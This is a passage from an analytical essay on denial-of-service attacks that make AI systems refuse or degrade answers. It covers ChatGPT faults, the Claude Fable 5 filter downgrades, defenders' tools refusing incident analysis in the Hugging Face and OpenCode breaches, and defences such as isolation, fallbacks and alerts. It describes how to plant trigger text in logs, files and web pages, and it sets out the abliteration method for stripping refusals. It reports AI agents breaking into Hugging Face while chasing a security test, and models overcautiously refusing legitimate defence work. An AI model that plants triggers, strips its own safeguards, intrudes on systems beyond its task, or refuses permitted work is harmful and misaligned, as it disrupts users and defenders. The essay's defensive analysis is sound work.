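Some propaganda is designed to prevent an answer. For example, a manufacturer might plant text that makes an AI system respond to every question about a product recall with a cheerful account of the company's charity work. The account may be true, and the manufacturer may be glad if people read it, but its purpose is to keep customers from learning about the recall. This is a behavioural denial-of-service attack on everyone who asks about the recall, because the manufacturer intends to block the answer and the planted text does block it.

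According to xAI, Grok was directed to give "a specific response on a political topic", which could mean adding to an answer or replacing it. Grok did answer the question in the baseball reply, which suggests an addition. On this evidence, an insider misused the system prompt to spread a political message, and any lost answers were probably a side effect.

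## Similar failures that no attacker caused

A chatbot can also refuse or write nonsense because its developer made a mistake or was too cautious. Users lose the same answers as they would in an attack, so these failures raise the question of whether the definition should require a deliberate act. A weakness is a property of the system that makes the failure possible, such as a filter that reacts to a harmless phrase. When a weakness deprives someone of an answer, the loss is an attack if somebody caused it on purpose and an accident otherwise. The same weakness can cause accidents for months before anyone exploits it.

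### Two faults in ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the failure to a change meant to improve the service. The change introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that represent words. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the software chose slightly wrong numbers, so the resulting text made no sense.

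The servers were running but people got gibberish instead of answers, so the incident met every condition for an attack except that nobody caused it deliberately. An outsider couldn't have exploited this weakness, because no user input or web page content triggered it. Someone inside OpenAI could have caused the same failure by introducing the bug on purpose.

Later that year, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names, the best known being David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. The error could have accidentally prevented a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer from getting a finished class list. But because the trigger was text, other people could also supply it. Ars Technica reported that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, had shown how someone could stop a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in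 faint type in an image. Sending the teacher such an image to stop her work would have been an attack using the same weakness.

### Blocked and downgraded requests on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a filter flags a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

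That average reveals little about any particular group of users. Anthropic also said it was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern those subjects, and that the filters trigger in 32 of them and in 10 other sessions. The overall rate is 4.2%, but the rate for biology and chemistry sessions is 80%. The 5% figure also includes requests that Anthropic was right to flag, so it doesn't measure how often the filters make mistakes.

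Most of these users got a weaker service rather than none. Opus 4.8 can answer many biology questions, though a gene-therapy researcher may have wanted Fable 5 for the harder ones. Anthropic's tests had found that models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, which matters in designing gene therapies. But Anthropic had announced the restriction at launch, so Fable 5 didn't yet offer the help this researcher wanted. Users had a stronger complaint if their questions had nothing to do with the restricted subjects and still set off a filter.

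Anthropic chose to be this cautious. In a later post about the cyber filter, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and the company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It therefore knew in advance that legitimate users would lose answers, so it seems too generous to call those losses accidental.

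Still, foreseeing a loss is different from intending it. One test is whether the plan would fail if users got their answers anyway. A manufacturer that plants text to hide a product recall would fail in that case, but Anthropic would have lost nothing if its filter had let every harmless question through. Anthropic also said it wanted to reduce the false alarms. Those blocks were a foreseen side effect of the filter, so they don't meet the condition of deliberateness.

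Anthropic's treatment of requests about building advanced AI is harder to excuse. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback in the subjects it listed, but AI development wasn't one of them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, the model would silently downgrade some of these requests. AI researchers complained, and the day after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the fallback visible. Software that used the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using its models to build competing AI systems and partly, it said, for national security.

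Here Anthropic did intend some users to get worse answers. Users breaking its terms weren't entitled to better ones, and even they received some answer, so this was not a denial of service. The secrecy mattered more for people whose permitted work triggered the filter by mistake. A researcher who sees a refusal can try another company's model, but one who receives a silently weakened answer will probably assume it is the best Fable 5 can do. That false belief resembles the effect of an integrity attack, even if every statement in the answer is true.

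By September, Anthropic had relaxed the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, interventions fell by 85% on medical or biology questions and, for some users, cyber interventions per session fell by roughly 60%. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's figures don't measure how many of the earlier blocks were mistakes, but adjusting the filters was enough to give these users more answers because no attacker was rewording text to keep them blocked.

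### Defenders refused by their own tools

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, including the intruder's commands and the code used to exploit flaws. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

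The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. The switch also kept the credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

A fuller report from the company later identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Some of the analysis evidently went through. The case also shows a limit of Anthropic's fallback, since passing a request from Fable to Opus doesn't help when both refuse it.

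These refusals look like mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Its post on the cyber filter lists analysing logs, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses, and describes any blocks on them as likely false positives. According to the same post, the filter should stop people from developing malware, stealing data and setting up hidden channels to control hacked machines. The log of a break-in is largely a record of such activities. The commands are the same whether someone is studying them or planning to run them, so the filter has to distinguish the two using the rest of the request.

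An attacker can also claim to be a defender. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence, which has made AI companies wary of loosening their filters. OpenAI responded by checking the customer instead of the request, and it admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders greater access.

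Three months later, something similar apparently happened to OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Its online platform, OpenCode Console, can store customers' API keys, which act as passwords for their accounts with AI companies. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reports that attackers got into an older system on the night before 17 October. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000.

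Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's founders, said that the attackers continued for 48 hours and that his team had to run its own AI agents continuously in response. According to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a South Korean report based on Axios' coverage, the models helped at first but began to refuse when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme of less restricted models for vetted defenders. The evidence for the refusals is Raad's own account, but it closely matches Hugging Face's.

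In both cases the defenders were entitled to use the models, the models were running, and the refusals resulted from the content of the requests. The intruders caused the refusals in the sense that their commands and code set off the filters, but no one has shown that they did so to stop the investigation. They are like the thief who breaks an assistant while stealing customer records, and who commits theft rather than denial of service.

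### Whether an intruder could do it on purpose

An intruder who expected the victim to use commercial models could exploit the weakness with little effort by running extra commands whose only purpose is to fill the logs with text that a filter is likely to block. If the victim's AI tools then refused to read the logs, all four conditions would hold, and the attack would come when the victim most needed those tools.

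An intruder who knows that his ordinary commands will cause refusals, and adds nothing to them, is harder to classify. He welcomes the effect, but he would have typed the same commands at a company without AI tools. Calling this a denial of service would make the definition too broad, because almost any break-in by a well-informed hacker could then count as one. A better definition would require that he added or chose something to cause the refusal.

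No source shows that kind of foresight at Hugging Face or OpenCode. The agents at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and Forlini reports that they were looking for answers that would let them pass a security test. A Hugging Face employee who investigated noted that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was only a simulation. Hugging Face mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity" in the log, but doesn't connect the decoys with the refusals. OpenCode linked its breach to large-scale distillation, which would give the attackers a reason to steal keys but not to disable anyone's AI tools.

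OpenCode's attackers could have known about the weakness, since Hugging Face had described it publicly in July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* had also warned defenders not to assume that their investigation tools would work on real attack material. These publications make it more plausible that attackers foresaw the failure in October than in July, but they aren't evidence that anyone acted on that knowledge.

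Malware authors have already planted text about weapons in the Hades packages and GuardBreaker for an AI scanner to read. If a victim's investigators later gave the same file to a commercial model, the text could stop that analysis too, so the attackers might need no extra work to disrupt the investigation.

Newer models may expose ordinary users to a milder form of the same weakness. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cyber checks on Claude Opus 5, which cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and connected tools. A probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. Text in any of the places the model reads from can trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8. Someone who planted such text in a shared file could push a colleague's work onto the older model. The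 colleague would get no answer only if Opus 4.8 also refused the text.

The Hugging Face case also makes it harder to apply the condition that someone acted deliberately, because no person had ordered the break-in. If an agent like those involved ever recorded a plan to plant text that would stop a defender's model, and carried it out, it would be sensible to treat the act as deliberate. The agent could also change the text when the defenders removed it, so the practical reason for the condition would still apply.

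### Telling an accident from an attack

A log can show which request a filter blocked, and sometimes the request's category, but not why the triggering text was there. If the agents at Hugging Face had run some commands purely to cause refusals, the company's records could have looked the same, with attack material going in and refusals coming out. Logs can also mislead, as Tom's did when usage-policy violations suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. While Fable 5's downgrades were silent, a user's own records might not have shown them.

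Staff can learn more by comparing refusals than by reading them one at a time. Suppose a company's assistant refuses 40 questions on a Monday, when it normally refuses two or three. If it retrieved a different document for each question, the most likely cause is a change to the filter, and other customers of the same AI company should be having the same trouble. If it retrieved the same page for 38 of them, that page is the more likely cause. Staff can test this by repeating the questions several times with and without the page.

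The test identifies the text that caused the refusals but not the motive of whoever put it there, who may have been a security officer warning colleagues about it. The page's edit history may help, especially if the author left a remark like the Wikipedia editor's comment about testing a "killswitch". The text's function may help too. A command that opens a locked account has an obvious use in a break-in, whereas the weapons passage in the Hades malware is in a comment that the computer skips, so it can only be meant for a reader. After the patch, a colleague might innocently paste the same warning again, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to keep rewording it until it causes refusals again.

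The best evidence of an attacker's intent comes from the attacker's side, and victims seldom get it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model had powered the agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the answer emerged four days later. While investigating its own systems, OpenAI had found some credentials, which it asked Hugging Face to revoke. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI could then explain what its agents had been trying to do. A criminal gang is unlikely to volunteer that information, so a company in OpenCode's position may never learn whether the refusals were part of the plan.

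## Defences and what they cost

Most defences work equally well against accidents and attacks, so an operator can protect a system against the next failure without knowing whether the last one was deliberate. Defences also have drawbacks, and some defences give an attacker a new way to cause trouble.

### Removing triggers and isolating outside text

The simplest defence is to delete known triggers before the model reads them. Tom's operator stopped the agent's failures by replacing the refusal test string, and Frichette recommends filtering it out of user input, retrieved documents and tool results. This sacrifices almost nothing, but it fails as soon as the attacker uses different text. An operator could filter out whole subjects instead, but an assistant that discarded everything about nuclear weapons couldn't help a pupil with an essay on Hiroshima. Steinberg and Gal point out that a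 robot that ignored words such as "stop" would also ignore its owner.

A malware scanner could delete comments from code, which would have removed the weapons text from the Hades packages. But Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post about the malware, noted that a model also reads variable names, which mean nothing to the computer. The scanner should also keep a record of what it deletes because, as Cohen argues, text written to manipulate an analyser is itself a reason to suspect the file.

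Another defence is to read the documents in separate requests before writing the answer. If an assistant puts five documents into one request and the filter reacts to one of them, the user gets no answer. The application could instead send each document in its own request, ask for the relevant facts, and pass only those facts to the model that writes the answer. One request would then fail, but the answer could still draw on the other four documents. The text that triggered the filter would also stay out of the main conversation, so it couldn't cause a refusal on every later turn. This takes six requests instead of one, and the earlier requests may leave out details the final model needs.

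This works only if the facts come back in a restricted form, because free text can carry planted instructions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents and found six in which models passed output to each other in chains, the longest with 12 steps. An instruction planted early in such a chain can affect decisions several steps later without anyone seeing it. A delivery assistant can avoid this by accepting only a date from the first model. The date could still be wrong, but it couldn't contain a trigger. An assistant that summarises long reports can't be as strict.

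Cohen also advises labelling a suspect file as data, by putting it in a clearly fenced block and telling the model to analyse the contents without obeying them. This adds only a sentence or two to each request. It may stop a model from following planted instructions, but it doesn't help with a filter that assesses the whole input. Even against planted instructions, Weng and colleagues got mixed results when they tested labels on three weaknesses. The label removed the effect of one attack and made no difference to another, while the third attack had no effect even without a label. By contrast, small changes to the programs' code stopped the original attack on all 38 weaknesses that they had triggered. Many of these attacks aimed at unauthorised actions, so the results are better evidence about planted instructions than about forced refusals.

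### Verifying who sent a signal

The defensive prompts tested on robots failed partly because the model received only a written transcript, which can't show who spoke. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend checking the voice before transcription. Giving the model the result of that check isn't enough. When the transcript labelled the owner's voice as verified and the planted phrase as unknown, InternVL's rate of hard stops fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Gemini's rose from 8.1% to 10.4% and Qwen's from 12.2% to 14.0%. It would be safer to keep unverified speech away from the model that chooses the robot's actions.

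But the robot would then ignore a visitor's real warning too. Steinberg and Gal suggest handling real emergencies with equipment that doesn't depend on the language model, such as a separate hazard detector or a hardware interlock that physically prevents dangerous movement, but they tested neither.

A company can apply the same principle to documents by letting its assistant search only pages written by known staff. This keeps out text planted by customers but not text planted by a disgruntled employee, and the assistant can no longer search what customers write in reviews and support tickets.

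### Pruning the conversation or switching models

Anthropic advises developers to reset the conversation automatically after a refusal. Clearing the whole history is easier than finding the offending turn, but it loses the user's work. It also lets an attacker plant a document that triggers a refusal and so wipes the conversation of everyone who retrieves it.

A more careful application would keep a copy of the history and remove only part of it. If one of 16 passages is responsible, testing half of the remaining passages each time will find it in four tries. Those tries take time, count towards the operator's usage limits and may cost money. The application must also block the document containing that passage at its source, or the next search may put it back into the conversation.

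Switching to another model can restore service even if the operator hasn't found the cause, as long as the second model's filter accepts the text. Anthropic warns developers to set this up on every path through their software, because calls that an agent makes from inside a tool don't inherit the setting. The second model also needs enough capacity. If planted text causes 300 refusals a minute and the second model's limit is 100 requests a minute, 200 requests a minute still fail. For some categories of refusal, Anthropic recommends no second model, so the refusal stands. Another company's model might accept the text, as several did in JFrog's test, but the operator would have to send its users' data to that company.

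An operator can also fall back on a fixed rule or a person. A shop's software can look up a parcel number and return the delivery date without using a language model, so a planted review has no effect on it. A person can answer questions the rule can't, such as whether a kettle is suitable for a caravan, but can't do so for thousands of customers at once.

### Alerting on refusals

Alerts can shorten an attack, but they don't prevent it. Because refusals arrive as successful responses, Anthropic advises developers to record each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and to raise an alert when the two counts diverge. The difference should show how many users were left without an answer.

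However, comparing total refusals with total fallback answers can miss failed requests, because a conversation that switches to the second model stays there for a while. Suppose the first model refuses ten requests. The second model answers one of them and then handles nine more turns in the same conversation, while the other nine refused requests get no answer. The totals are ten refusals and ten fallback answers, so the alert does not trigger even though nine requests have failed. To avoid this, the operator has to match each fallback answer to the refusal that caused it. The refusal count also needs its own alert, or the operator could miss an attack that pushes everyone onto a weaker model.

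Keyword searches can easily miscount refusals. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find security flaws, tried terms such as "refused" and "sorry", but these also matched ordinary technical messages such as "connection refused". It searched instead for the exact wording of the provider's block and found refusals in 25.0% of runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, although nobody was trying to cause them.

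A small attack would be hard to notice against that background. If a security team made 100 such runs a day with a 42.4% refusal rate, chance alone would put most days between about 33 and 52 refusals. Five extra refusals would not stand out there, but they would be obvious to a shop whose assistant normally refuses two or three questions a day. Neither would notice an attack that produced poems or gibberish, because those aren't refusals.

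### Why a refusal is not a pass

A scanner needs three results: it found a problem, it completed the check and found none, or it didn't complete the check. A refusal belongs in the third group, because it doesn't show whether the file is safe and the file's author may have caused it. Cohen calls a refusal "a null result, not a green light", and recommends sending the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the code can run harmlessly) or a person. ESET likewise advises running further checks when output is missing, and not letting any model declare code safe on its own.

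Counting every refusal as a detection would also be wrong, because filters often block legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US college network-defence competition. The models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests and 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure.

In 30 of the 40 agents that Weng and colleagues studied, the software sometimes responded to an invalid reply by using a default or treating the failure as a normal result. STORM, a research agent, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a refusal that begins with "I can't help" counts as approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. Five of the check's six possible outcomes allow the action, including those for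 an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but it reports these errors as approvals.

These faults are common but seldom sufficient for an attack. Weng and colleagues counted 146 of them and found only one whose fix would have even partly blocked an attack they judged technically possible. However, they excluded faults that needed a non-default setting, and a company that turns on an optional security check would still be relying on that check.

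### A code-review pipeline

Suppose a software company receives 200 proposed code changes a day. An AI reviewer checks each change, and the company's software merges it if the reviewer reports no problems. An outsider submits a change that steals passwords and includes a comment that triggers the reviewer's filter. The reviewer refuses to continue and reports no problems, so the software merges the change.

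The company then holds every blocked change for a person to review. The filter normally blocks eight changes a day, well below the 48 that two staff can check together. The next malicious change waits in their queue, and they reject it.

The attacker can now use the queue to stop work. If he submits 100 harmless changes a day, each with text that trips the filter, the staff receive 108 changes a day and can check only 48. The backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 300 after five days. An urgent security fix that trips the filter by accident would then wait more than six working days. A single planted file could cause even more delay if the reviewer read it alongside every change, because all 200 would go into the queue. ESET warns of the same tactic, in which attackers slow the response by steering agents towards actions that need human review.

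The attack resembles resource exhaustion in that more staff would clear the backlog, but the scarce resource is people's time, and refusals create the demand for it. The company can limit the damage by giving each contributor a separate place in the queue, so that the attacker's 100 changes mostly delay one another. It can also have a second model review held changes first. If that model completed three quarters of the reviews, only 27 of the 108 would need a human reviewer. But the attacker can open more accounts, and the same text may trip the second model's filter too. The company might also have to make unknown contributors wait longer than established ones, which is unfair to honest newcomers.

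### The dispute over cautious models

In June 2026, John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers will use. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, similarly argues that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses legitimate work, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback model ready or start with one that won't refuse.

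Bianco is right that the most determined attackers can avoid refusals, but he overstates the point by saying that refusals don't hinder attackers at all. Forbidden text stopped most of the attacks in Tracebit's July tests, and weaker filters would also weaken that defence.

Removing safety training did not solve the problem either in Steinberg and Gal's robot tests, which included a version of Qwen without it. The planted warnings brought this version to a hard stop in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. It also disrupted its own work far more often without an attack. It never responded to a genuine hazard, and the original did so only 1.6% of the time.

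This test can't settle the question for filters on text. Steinberg and Gal altered only one model, and they describe the result as evidence about Qwen alone. They also changed the model itself, whereas a separate filter blocked the malware analysis in Cohen's test. Removing a model's own tendency to refuse would leave that filter in place.

The way developers remove refusals suggests another reason. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method, called abliteration. Developers record the model's internal activity on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, and average each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* associated with refusal. They then reduce the part of the model's activity *h* along this direction: *h*′ = *h* − α*r*(*r*ᵀ*h*), where α sets how much to remove. This change might not affect a robot that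 halts when it hears "stop", because the robot is obeying an instruction rather than refusing one. Steinberg and Gal also attribute the halting mainly to the model's habit of following instructions. The poor normal performance could be damage from the alteration, in which case it doesn't show how a model never trained to refuse would behave.

*Beyond Refusal* compares how models perform on security work with and without their refusal training. In one test, two versions of Gemma wrote repairs for flaws in Java code. The version without refusal training (the "abliterated" version) produced usable patches 67.8% of the time and patches that compiled 32.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% and 9.0% for the original. A patch that compiles doesn't necessarily fix the flaw. The original did better on several simpler tasks, such as deciding whether code was vulnerable, particularly when the request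 used ordinary code-review language. Both versions usually gave usable answers on the broader tasks, so most of the difference there didn't come from outright refusals. Li and colleagues don't conclude that developers should remove safeguards, and they didn't study external filters.

A more promising compromise is to give vetted defenders more freedom, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Claiming authorisation in the prompt doesn't seem to work, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users did so. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, recommends applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which relax restrictions on authorised work such as malware analysis. Defenders need to apply before an incident, though, and a thief who took over a vetted account would gain the same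 freedom.

### Refusing without harming the user

The dispute so far concerns when a model should refuse. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) argued that how it refuses also matters. In hadad's view, the model should stop and tell the user that it can't continue. The provider may ban the account or notify the authorities, but the model itself should not sabotage the user's work or lock them out.

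The argument matters for denial of service because a third party can cause the refusal. If an agent locks out users it believes are doing something terrible, an attacker only has to make a user look guilty, for example with a planted file or a forged email. hadad mentions an AI that locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours, and imagines a hospital losing access to its medical records after a false alarm during routine maintenance. The hospital is hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound. A lockout can take away systems that worked without the AI, as well as the help that an ordinary refusal withholds.

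In one of hadad's examples, an attacker exploits the fallback that Anthropic recommends by planting text about hacking on a web page. When an agent reads the page, the text triggers the safety filter and the system passes the task to a weaker model. If that model is easier to manipulate, other instructions on the page may succeed where they would have failed against the first model. hadad gives no test results, and a less capable model isn't always easier to manipulate, but the risk is plausible because Anthropic does send some flagged requests to less capable models.

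Stopping and notifying the user would prevent this downgrade, but an attacker who only wants to cause a refusal would then succeed. The better choice depends on what the system can do. A shop's chatbot that only answers questions can switch models at little risk and keep answering customers. An agent that can send payments or delete files should stop, or continue on the second model with those powers disabled until a person has checked the text that triggered the filter.
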